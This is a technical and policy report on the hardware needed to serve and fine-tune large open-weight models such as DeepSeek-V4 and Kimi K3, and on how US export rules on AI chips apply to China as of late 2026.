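# Running and fine-tuning frontier-class open models on older, export-compliant and Chinese chips

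## What serving and fine-tuning an open model require of a chip

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Once the weights are released, the developer can no longer refuse a user or switch the model off, as it could if it kept the model on its own servers, and the main practical limit on use is hardware. The United States restricts exports of the fastest AI chips to China and some other countries, mainly based on a measure of arithmetic speed called total processing performance (TPP). How much these rules also limit the use of open-weight models depends on what people can do with other hardware: gaming cards, data-centre cards of the A100 generation from 2020, Huawei's Ascend chips, and the H20, which Nvidia designed to stay under the American limits.

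Four properties of a chip matter for serving and fine-tuning an open model. Memory capacity is the number of bytes the chip's fast memory can hold. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can move from that memory to the arithmetic units. Arithmetic speed is the number of additions and multiplications the chip can do per second, usually given in trillions (teraFLOP/s). The fourth property is the bandwidth and delay of the links between chips, which matter when a model is too big for one chip, as all the strongest open models are. A chip can be strong in one property and weak in another. The H20, for example, has high memory bandwidth but low arithmetic speed.

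### How a large model produces text

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. To produce a token, the chip passes a long list of numbers through the model's layers, multiplying it by each layer's weights. Each weight in use requires two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition.

Nearly all the strongest open models are mixtures of experts (MoE). Most layers of such a model contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses 16 of 896 experts per token, according to *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* by LMSYS, the organisation behind the serving program SGLang. An MoE model's total parameters are all its weights, which the machine must store because the next token may go to any expert. Its active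 parameters are the much smaller number used for one token. Experts make up over 90% of the parameters in many recent open models, according to *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), so using only a few experts per token greatly reduces arithmetic and memory traffic but does not reduce storage.

A chip answers a request in two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt, many tokens at a time, and uses each weight it fetches from memory for all of them, so arithmetic speed limits this phase. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time because each token depends on the one before. For a single request, it must fetch all the active weights again for every token and does very little arithmetic with them, so memory bandwidth often limits the speed. Users notice prefill as the time to first token and decode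 as the time per output token.

During both phases, the chip stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token it has processed, because it needs them to process later tokens. This store is called the KV cache. Each active request has its own cache, which grows with the length of the text.

### The strongest open models in December 2026

The largest open models are Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its successor Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has the same number according to its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. Moonshot released the K3.1 Pro weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the company's most capable open-weight model in the three-trillion-parameter class, with a context window of a million tokens.

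DeepSeek, another Chinese company, published two models in April. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 284 billion total and 13 billion active. In September DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1-Flash, reported that it beat V4-Pro on performance, cost and speed, and began sending all V4-Pro requests to it until a V4.1-Pro is ready. The company's release list, shown beside the notes for an older model in DeepSeek (2025), had no V4.1-Pro as of 13 November 2026. V4-Pro still matters for hardware questions because engineers have published detailed work on it for both the H20 and Huawei's chips, and its weights remain in circulation even if DeepSeek stops serving it.

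| Model | Total parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 16 of 896 experts (K3) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in lookup tables | 8 billion in prefill, 16 billion in decode |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 375 billion | 23 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion |

Size is a poor guide to rank in this table. *K2-Horizon* (2026) ranks its 375-billion-parameter model first or second among open models on most tests of coding and of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools). It trails on scientific reasoning, where GLM-5.2, a 753-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai, does much better. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that a new round of fine-tuning at the end of July lifted the smaller V4-Flash past V4-Pro on independent tests, with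 no change of architecture. Very large models seem to keep an advantage in specialist knowledge. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its model trails "giant models" on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge, but claims parity with closed frontier models on the standard agent tests. A model a fifth the size of V4-Pro can now do much of the same work, which is good news for people with modest hardware.

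### Whether the weights fit

The first calculation is the simplest:

weight memory = total parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter takes two bytes in BF16, a 16-bit format common in training. Quantisation means storing or computing the numbers with fewer bits. FP8 and INT8 take one byte per parameter, and FP4 takes half a byte. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's parameters would therefore take 3.2 terabytes in BF16, 1.6 terabytes in FP8 and 0.8 terabytes in FP4. The published files total 865 gigabytes, a figure that 4o4-ai's *deepseek v4 almost on the frontier a fraction of the price* repeats from the programmer Simon Willison. The small excess over 800 gigabytes is expected because DeepSeek keeps only the routed experts in FP4 and the rest at higher precision.

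The formula can give the wrong size for a model whose parts are stored in different formats. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide from the makers of another serving program, breaks down that model's 511 gigabytes by component. The experts, including those of a small helper model, are in four-bit form and take 259.5 GiB (a GiB is about 1.07 gigabytes). The lookup tables are in eight-bit form and take 183.1 GiB, and the scaling factors that four-bit and eight-bit formats need add another 21.9 GiB. Multiplying the model's 748 billion parameters by half a byte gives only 374 gigabytes, so a buyer who relied on that figure would have too little memory.

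Quantisation helps even old chips that have no circuits for four-bit arithmetic. They can store weights in four bits and convert them before calculating, which saves memory capacity and bandwidth. They miss the extra speed of calculating in four bits, but this matters little for V4, whose experts multiply FP4 weights by FP8 inputs. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that existing hardware performs that operation no faster than plain FP8. DeepSeek also trained the model with the four-bit format in place, so the weights adapted to it during training instead of being compressed only afterwards.

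At 865 gigabytes, V4-Pro needs eleven 80-gigabyte cards or twenty-eight 32-gigabyte gaming cards just to load. The KV cache takes additional memory. For Kimi K3, LMSYS calculates about 27 kilobytes per token on each GPU (graphics processing unit, the usual AI chip), plus a fixed block of about 54 megabytes per request when eight GPUs share the model. A request that fills the million-token context therefore takes about 27 gigabytes, and the usual way of dividing a layer among GPUs puts a full copy on each one.

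DeepSeek has worked hard to shrink this cache. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs a tenth of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 needs. The part of V4.1-Flash's cache that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token, or under one gigabyte for a million tokens. Smaller caches help hardware with little memory, although V4.1-Flash offsets some of that benefit because it has over three times the weights of V4-Flash.

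Expert offloading saves fast memory by keeping most experts in the computer's ordinary memory. The main processor computes them there, or the graphics card fetches them when a token needs them. Zheng and colleagues found this worthwhile even on machines with enough fast memory to hold everything. On eight Nvidia L4s, which are small data-centre cards, keeping all experts on the cards left room for a KV cache of 124,000 tokens, and offloading raised this to 1.1 million. However, offloading makes some of the weights much slower to use.

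### How fast the answer comes

For one request at a time, decoding has a ceiling:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights

V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters take up 49 gigabytes at one byte each and 24.5 at half a byte, and the published mix of formats falls between the two. Each terabyte per second of memory bandwidth therefore allows at most 20 to 41 tokens per second. A good gaming card has one to two terabytes per second. Eight data-centre chips with 4 terabytes per second each have a combined 32, which limits them to roughly 650 to 1,300 tokens per second if they divide every layer evenly.

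The formula leaves out arithmetic speed, and a comparison in LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* suggests that this is about right. The B300, one of Nvidia's newest data-centre chips, has 45.6 times the peak arithmetic speed of an H20 and 1.67 times its bandwidth, but it generated text only 1.42 times as fast for a single request. The comparison is loose because it uses the best rate observed on each chip and counts the B300's arithmetic in FP4 and the H20's in FP8, but correcting for this would not bring the two ratios close together.

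Real systems fall well short of the ceiling because GPUs also spend time starting operations and exchanging results. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, and each token requires a long series of small operations and exchanges between GPUs. LMSYS found that these delays mattered more than arithmetic when serving one request at a time, and raised the speed to about 113 tokens per second, mostly by merging operations and shortening the exchanges. It then reached about 423 tokens per second by adding speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. The formula limits the number of passes through the large model per second, and a good draft model lets each pass produce several tokens.

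A service with many users runs more efficiently by batching, or decoding many requests together, because each weight fetched from memory can then be used for several requests. Zheng and colleagues approximate the time for a set of experts as either the operations divided by arithmetic speed or the bytes moved divided by memory bandwidth, whichever is larger. Operations grow with the number of tokens, while bytes grow only with the number of different experts those tokens use.

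A sparse model therefore needs large batches before batching helps much. If Kimi K3's router spread its choices evenly, eight simultaneous requests would make 128 choices among 896 experts and hit about 120 different ones, so the chip would fetch nearly as many expert weights per token as for a single request. A chip with 400 teraFLOP/s and 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth can do 100 operations for every byte it reads. At half a byte per weight and two operations per weight and token, its arithmetic units are fully busy once each expert receives 25 tokens. Each token uses 16 of the 896 experts, so that takes a batch of 1,400. With smaller batches, doubling the chip's arithmetic speed would not speed up the expert layers. Actual routers favour some experts over others, which changes these numbers but not their order of magnitude.

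Serving many requests at once greatly increases total throughput. The LMSYS system that generated 113 tokens per second for one request reached a total throughput of 2,808 tokens per second per GPU with many requests, when separate groups of GPUs handled prefill and decode.

### What the links must carry

Engineers split a model across chips in three main ways, each of which loads the links between chips differently. Tensor parallelism cuts every layer into slices, one per chip, and the chips must combine their partial results in every layer before continuing. It gives the fastest single answers but is most sensitive to delay. In the work on Kimi K3, each microsecond saved in this exchange cut the time per token by a microsecond. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a run of whole layers, so the only traffic is the output that one stage passes to the next. During prefill of long prompts,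 the LMSYS team could overlap 91% of this communication with computation. Expert parallelism puts whole experts on different chips and sends each token to the chips that hold its experts.

*DeepSeek-V4* derives a rule for how much link bandwidth a chip needs. When a token visits an expert in V4-Pro, the chip performs 6*hd* operations, where *h* is the length of the token's list of numbers and *d* is the inner width of the expert. The links carry 3*h* bytes, one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. The ratio is 2*d*, or 6,144 operations per byte. To transfer data without delaying computation, a chip therefore needs one gigabyte per second of link bandwidth for every 6.1 teraFLOP/s of computation, and faster links add little beyond that point. A chip with 1,000 teraFLOP/s needs about 163 gigabytes per second, and one with 300 needs about 49. Chips with slower arithmetic need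 less bandwidth to stay busy, which is one reason they do better in large groups than their specifications suggest. DeepSeek tested its method of overlapping communication with computation on Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips, and measured speed-ups of 1.50 to 1.73 times on general workloads over versions without it.

### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, on new examples or new tasks. Its arithmetic follows a third rule of thumb:

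training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Two of the six operations belong to the forward pass, the same computation as serving. The other four belong to the backward pass, which computes how each weight contributed to the error. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which by this rule took 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. A chip with a peak of 1,000 teraFLOP/s that turns 30% of it into useful work (its model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU) would need about a thousand years to do that. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens, a substantial set of examples, takes 2.9 × 10²⁰ operations, which the same chip could finish in eleven days. Sixty-four chips, each a tenth as fast, would need less than two days.

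Arithmetic is thus a modest obstacle to fine-tuning, and memory is the serious one. In full-parameter post-training every weight changes, and the usual recipe keeps about 16 bytes for each:

- 2 bytes for the weight in BF16
- 2 bytes for its gradient, the direction in which to change it
- 12 bytes for the optimiser, the procedure that applies the changes: a precise copy of the weight and two running averages of past gradients, at 4 bytes each

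The rule counts total parameters, since training may change any expert. For V4-Pro it gives 25.6 terabytes, which is thirty times the size of the published files and would fill 320 cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The intermediate results of the forward pass need additional memory. Other optimisers can reduce the total somewhat. DeepSeek trained most of V4 with Muon, which keeps a single running average and would lower the requirement to 12 bytes per parameter if all else stayed the same.

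LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids most of this. It freezes the weight matrix *W* and learns a correction *BA*, the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096 and the inner width is 16, *B* and *A* together have 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in *W*. Only these need gradients and optimiser state. The frozen weights can stay compressed, and skipping their gradients in the backward pass cuts the six operations to about four. The machine must still hold the entire model and run it forwards and backwards.

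In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers to each task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Most of the work this adds is decoding, so the trainer needs a serving system as well as a training system and must copy each model update to the serving system. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning heavily in V4's post-training. It first trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding, agent work and other fields, each on example answers and then with reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to imitate the specialists on text that the single model had generated.

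LoRA also works with reinforcement learning. LMSYS trained adapters for Kimi K3 on 64 of Nvidia's GB300 chips while the same chips generated answers from the four-bit weights. After each step, it transferred only the adapters from training to generation. In twelve hours the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest with 30 questions, rose from 43.3% to 76.7%, though one short test is weak evidence of general ability. Full training of K3 at 16 bytes per parameter would not fit on those chips, because it would need 44.8 terabytes of memory and they have about 18.

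DeepSeek's October update of V4.1-Flash shows how much a developer can gain from further training. The update changed only the weights, and the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 31.2 to 42.3, according to DeepSeek's figures as relayed by vLLM.

### One user, one organisation, a mass service

Whether a chip is enough depends on how many people it must serve. The least demanding case is one user making one request at a time. The weights must fit in the chip's memory or, if need be, in ordinary system memory, and decoding should reach about ten tokens per second, somewhat faster than most people read. That speed is enough for conversation but slow for reasoning models and agents, which write at length before they answer. In its published tests, DeepSeek allowed V4.1-Flash at least 256,000 tokens per answer, which would take about seven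 hours to generate at ten tokens per second.

Serving one organisation means handling from a few to a few dozen requests at once, with limits on the time to first token and the time per output token. Zheng and colleagues designed their offloading system for this load and tested it with up to 16 simultaneous requests. Memory for the KV cache becomes a constraint, and prefill speed starts to matter because users who paste in long documents share a queue with everyone else.

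A mass service handles thousands of simultaneous requests or more, so it can fill the large batches that benefit from faster arithmetic. It needs good links between chips, and it competes on cost and electricity per token. As an indication of scale, DeepSeek invites customers who plan to run V4.1-Flash on 2,000 GPUs and a storage cluster to contact it.

Fine-tuning is harder to place on this scale, because one group with enough hardware can do it for everyone else. The fine-tuned weights are as easy to copy as the originals, and anyone who downloads them needs only enough hardware to run the model.

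## Which chips United States export rules cover

Whether someone can legally buy a chip depends on where it is going, who owns the buyer, and the date. A seller can ship an Nvidia A100 to a German company without an American licence, unless that company belongs to a Chinese group. Until late summer 2022, Nvidia could also ship A100s to China without a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Department of Commerce, writes and enforces these rules. It issued its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022 and rewrote them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The regulations sort countries into groups, of which D:5 holds those under an American arms embargo, including China. The chip rules treat Macau the same way. Groups D:1 and D:4 hold other countries that raise security or missile concerns, such as Vietnam and the United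 Arab Emirates.

### Total processing performance and performance density

The main measure is TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprints its definition:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (D = A × B + C), in trillions per second. The TPP formula includes a 2 because data sheets count each step as two operations. TPP is therefore the speed on the data sheet times the number of bits in the format. The H20 does 296 teraFLOP/s in FP8, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. In BF16 it does 148 teraFLOP/s, which gives the same TPP (148 × 16 = 2,368). Most chips double their speed when the numbers are half as long, so the choice of format rarely changes the TPP. When formats give different results, the highest one counts.

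Nvidia advertises its gaming cards with a speed that assumes half the weights are zero and can be skipped. This doubles the figure, so it has to be halved to get the ordinary, dense speed that the rules use.

The other measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres, counting only dies made with non-planar transistors. Limits on performance density cover small, efficient chips that each stay under a TPP limit but that a buyer could combine in large numbers.

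The thresholds are in an entry of the control list called 3A090. Its upper tier, 3A090.a, covers chips with either

- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

The lower tier, 3A090.b, covers chips with either

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a performance density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

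Nvidia's published specifications give these results:

| Card | Dense speed (teraFLOP/s) | TPP | Performance density | Tier by the numbers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 in FP8 | 2,368 | 2.9 | none |
| RTX 3090 | 142 in FP16 | 2,272 | 3.6 | lower |
| A100 | 312 in BF16 | 4,992 | 6.0 | upper |
| H100 and H200 | 1,979 in FP8 | 15,832 | 19.4 | upper |
| RTX 4090 | 660.6 in FP8 | 5,285 | 8.7 | upper |
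| RTX 4090 D (China) | 588.5 in FP8 | 4,708 | 7.7 | upper |
| RTX 5090 | 1,676 in FP4 | 6,704 | 8.9 | upper |
| RTX 5090 D (China) | 1,187.5 in FP4 | 4,750 | 6.3 | upper |

The A100's total processing performance (TPP) is only 4% above the 4,800 threshold. Neither TPP nor performance density, the rules' other measure, includes memory capacity or memory bandwidth. The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP but more memory bandwidth, at 4 terabytes per second compared with 3.35.

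### Gaming and workstation cards

A note to 3A090 excludes any chip that is "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and has a TPP below 4,800. Without this note, every gaming card in the table would need a licence for China. The RTX 3090 qualifies easily. Nvidia built the RTX 4090 D and 5090 D to qualify, and their TPPs are 92 and 50 points below the limit. If Nvidia marketed either card for data centres, its performance density would put it in the upper tier.

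The test depends on how the manufacturer designs and sells the card, not on what the buyer plans to do with it. RTX 4090 Ds do not become data-centre chips under 3A090 when a Chinese company fills a hall with them, though separate controls on military users and supercomputers still apply. Marketing can matter even when the silicon is the same. Nvidia sells its RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, with a TPP of around 8,000, in workstation and server editions, and only the workstation edition can use the easier procedure for powerful cards not made for data centres.

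The full RTX 4090 and 5090 also fall under that procedure, because their TPP exceeds 4,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* sets out two exceptions from the licence requirement. For China and for Chinese-owned buyers anywhere, the exporter must have a written purchase order and notify the Bureau at least 25 days before shipping, stating the card's TPP and performance density and providing evidence of how the maker markets it. The Bureau then either confirms the exception or requires a licence application. For countries in groups D:1 and D:4, a purchase order is enough.

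Notification suits an exporter selling five hundred cards to one university. It can't be used to stock shops, because each notification may name only one end user and no distributor may take part, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance page *License exceptions*. These limits alone would explain why Nvidia makes separate gaming cards for China.

Nvidia replaced the RTX 5090 D in August 2025 with the 5090 D V2, which has the same arithmetic speed but 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32 and 1.34 terabytes per second of bandwidth instead of 1.79. The published thresholds did not require these cuts. Nvidia probably made them because of a letter it had received in April.

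### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rewrite of the rules, to fit just within the thresholds. A version 1.4% faster would have reached a TPP of 2,400 and been in the lower tier. The H20 is in neither tier, and Nvidia sold it in China without a licence throughout 2024.

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to ship the H20 to China, to other D:5 countries, or to companies headquartered in any of them. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covers any other chip that reaches the H20's memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. It also said the government's stated concern was Chinese supercomputers. The Bureau can impose such requirements on a single company by letter without amending the regulations, so 3A090 alone does not show that Nvidia needs a licence to ship the H20 to China.

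Nvidia announced in July 2025 that it expected licences to sell the H20 in China, and in August the US government began to grant them in return for 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese officials had summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip and were discouraging companies from buying it. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

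New H20s for China still need a licence. The January 2026 rule on the H200 also created a route to a licence for "less advanced chips", and the H20 is far below that rule's performance limits. But the rule caps a product's exports to China at half the amount its maker has shipped to customers in the United States. Nvidia made the H20 for China and has sold hardly any in the United States, so its allowance would be close to zero. It is also doubtful that the policy, which was written for chips in 3A090, applies to the H20, which needs a licence because of a letter. The practical option is still an individual licence like those the government granted in 2025. Chinese officials have told companies to avoid the H20.

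### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Its TPP is more than three times the upper-tier limit. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed applications to send it to China under a presumption of denial, which in practice was a ban. In December 2025, President Trump announced that the government would allow sales to approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25% of the revenue. The Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into effect on 15 January.

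Under this rule the Bureau decides case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, at 15,832 and 4,800, is at about three-quarters of both limits. The A100 and H100 are under them too, while Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chips such as the B300 are well over. An applicant must accept a long list of conditions:

- American customers must not face delays because of the exports, and the exports must not take up foundry capacity needed for them.
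- The TPP exported to China, added up over all units of the product, may not exceed 50% of the TPP shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment on American soil.
- The buyer must keep out military users and screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The applicant must list all remote customers who are based in, or owned from, China and seven other countries.
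- If the buyer rents out the chips, neither it nor its customers may transfer model weights trained on them to users whom the licence does not name, unless the Bureau agrees.

The condition on weights appears to bar a Chinese lab that trained a model on rented, licensed H200s from releasing it openly without the Bureau's permission, because publishing weights transfers them to everyone. A lab that bought H200s for its own use and rented none out would not face this restriction.

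The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Shipments from any other country, and shipments to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, still face a presumption of denial. A Chinese company might get a licence for H200s in Shanghai but would probably be refused the same chips for its data centre in Malaysia.

The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the rule to bring only about 100 more licence applications a year. Deliveries of the H200 were still negligible by July 2026, and Nvidia ended the sales in November. The conditions and official Chinese resistance, which the H20 also met, are both plausible reasons that so few were sold. The rule remains in force, so someone may still apply for a licence to supply H200s to a Chinese buyer, but Nvidia no longer sells the chip.

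### Rented chips and the rule of 19 November 2026

A company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent one abroad, and for years the export rules did not restrict this. The Bureau concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that needed a licence to import H100s could therefore use them in someone else's data centre in Singapore.

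The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May, confirmed that sellers have needed a licence since November 2023 to supply Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Some exporters had begun to doubt this after the government stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes how the scheme sorted countries into three tiers, with China in the lowest.

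Nvidia restricted rentals before the government did. According to Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, the company set its overseas cloud partners a quota of 51% for non-Chinese customers. Ten days later, on 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release, credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule and gives its purpose as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. ("Super Intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for AI.)

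The rule requires a licence to ship an advanced chip to a data centre anywhere if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, another D:5 country or Macau. The Bureau reviews these applications case by case. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined TPP above 12,000,000, which is about 758 H100s, 2,400 A100s or 220 B300s.

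The total includes all chips these customers can access at one data centre or at several linked ones, meaning sites that share work and data over a network as a single system. As Morrison Foerster describe it, chips at unlinked sites are not added together, so a Chinese company might rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators without any of them needing a licence. Only chips in 3A090 and products that contain them count, which includes the full RTX 5090 but not the RTX 4090 D.

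A data centre also needs a licence under the rule if it starts to provide significant computing power to Chinese-owned companies after its chips have arrived. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The rules exempt only one use, commercial recommender systems, which pick products for shoppers or posts for social media users. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. They are a large part of what Chinese retail and social media companies run, so the exemption leaves much ordinary business unrestricted.

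The rule also adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Bureau considers the risk of diversion from these countries unusually high. The requirement applies to all customers except companies with American headquarters or an American parent, which are exempt if the seller reports the transactions. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries, and the Bureau warns that governments that tolerate evasion could face penalties, including import restrictions. The licence requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 from before the AI Diffusion Rule apply again, and the Diffusion Rule has been formally rescinded. Its removal also ended the only American export classification for model weights, which had never applied to weights that anyone could download.

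### Inference, fine-tuning and small rentals

According to its summary, the November rule aims to undermine the ability of Chinese companies to train advanced models with American chips. Later, the text also mentions computing power for "training or running of advanced SI models". The licence requirement depends on volume and, except for recommender systems, not on how the customer uses the chips. Inference and fine-tuning are therefore covered, as training is, once the total exceeds 12 million.

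That is a high threshold for anything except training from scratch. LMSYS trained adapters for Kimi K3 on 64 GB300 chips, which have a combined TPP of about 3.8 million, a third of the threshold. Full-parameter post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take at least 320 80 GB A100s, with a combined TPP of 1.6 million. An operator could provide Chinese customers with 47 copies of V4-Pro for inference, each on 16 H100s, without a licence.

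Training V4-Pro from scratch on 758 H100s running at 30% of their peak speed would take about sixteen months, too long for a lab that wants to keep up with its competitors. The threshold therefore fits the stated aim fairly well, because it slows the training of new models without affecting most users of existing ones.

Even a small rental may exceed the limit if it shares a building with larger ones. The text refers in one place to computing power for "companies" and in another to power for "an entity", so it is not entirely clear whether the 12 million limit applies to all Chinese-owned customers together or to each separately. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators consider keeping chips for these customers apart from the rest, which makes most sense if the limit applies to the customers together. On that reading, a Chinese-owned start-up renting eight H100s in a data centre where a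 large Chinese company already uses 750 would push the total over the limit.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

A Chinese company needs no American licence to buy an Ascend chip from Huawei, but American rules affect how many Huawei can make. 3A090.c restricts exports to China of high-bandwidth memory, which every large AI chip needs. The rules also restrict manufacturing abroad. A foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise, for instance because an approved designer vouches for the chip's performance or because the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The November rule removed some of these options for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips.

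Using Ascend chips outside China carries a legal risk. The Bureau warned in May 2025 that Huawei probably designed or made the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D with American technology and without the necessary licence, so using them could breach American export rules.

### Chips already delivered and second-hand sales

American export controls still apply to a chip after its first sale. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and passing it to a new user within the same country is a transfer. Either may need a licence, but continuing to use a chip that arrived lawfully does not. Chinese companies that bought A100s before the 2022 controls may keep using them to run any open model that fits.

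A sale of those A100s from one Chinese company to another is a transfer that needs a licence, and the Bureau presumes denial. The same is true of a used A100 that a European dealer sends to China. A used-card dealer in the United States could in theory apply under the January rule, but would need sales records for the whole American market and an independent laboratory. These rules may not restrain trade inside China much, because American officials have few ways to detect a sale between two companies there.

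Used gaming cards can be resold more freely. 3A090 does not cover the RTX 3090 or 4090 D. One of the exceptions in § 740.8 authorises resale of a full RTX 4090 within China if the seller has a written purchase order. The rule for the H20 is less certain. The government sent its letter to Nvidia, and such letters normally bind the company that receives them, so reselling an H20 inside China seems not to require a licence.

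Some Chinese-owned data centres outside China may hold chips that sellers supplied without the required licence. In its May guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security allowed genuine operators who otherwise follow the rules to keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice". This permission does not cover smuggled chips. Downing puts the black-market price of a rack of B300s at $2.8 million.

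### Status by hardware and destination

The table covers new shipments in December 2026. "Barred" means that a licence is legally possible but the Bureau presumes denial. The table omits countries such as Russia and Iran, which face wider sanctions.

| Hardware | China | Chinese-owned buyer elsewhere | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Germany, Japan and similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
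| RTX 3090, 4090 D, 5090 D V2 | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| RTX 4090, 5090 | Notification for a single named user, otherwise licensed | As for China | Licensed, unless the buyer is American-owned or an exception applies | Free* |
| H20 | Licensed, by letter to Nvidia | Licensed, by letter to Nvidia | Free | Free |
| A100, H100, H200 | Licensed case by case if shipped from the United States, otherwise barred | Barred | Licensed, unless the buyer is American-owned | Free* |
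| B300 and other Blackwell data-centre chips | Barred | Barred | Licensed, unless the buyer is American-owned | Free* |
| Huawei Ascend | No American licence needed to buy from Huawei | Legal risk for users | Legal risk for users | Legal risk for users |

\* Licensed if the chips are for a data centre that will provide Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million TPP.

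## Serving large open models on gaming and workstation cards

Gaming cards are the easiest AI hardware to buy, in China as elsewhere, but none has enough memory to hold a frontier-class open model. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, and even DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the smaller strong models, has 145 GiB of weights. It still runs on a single 5090 at over 20 tokens per second if the computer keeps most of the weights in system RAM.

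### How the card and the processor share the work

About 137 GiB of V4-Flash's weights belong to routed experts, and each token uses only some of them. Every token uses the other 8 GiB, mainly the attention layers and the shared experts. The card keeps those 8 GiB permanently, along with the KV cache, and fills the rest of its memory with routed experts that recent tokens have used. System memory holds the full set of experts. LMSYS's *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels* (2025) explains that attention and shared experts need the card's speed, while a processor with plenty of memory can handle the sparsely used experts well enough.

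To produce a token, the computer repeats the same steps in every layer:

1. The card computes attention and runs the router, which picks six of the layer's 256 experts.
2. The card computes those of the six that it already holds.
3. For each missing expert, the program has a choice. The processor can compute the expert directly from system memory, so only a short list of numbers travels between processor and card. Alternatively, the card can fetch the expert's weights over PCIe, the connection between a graphics card and the rest of the computer, and keep them for later tokens.
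4. The card adds up the results and moves on to the next layer.

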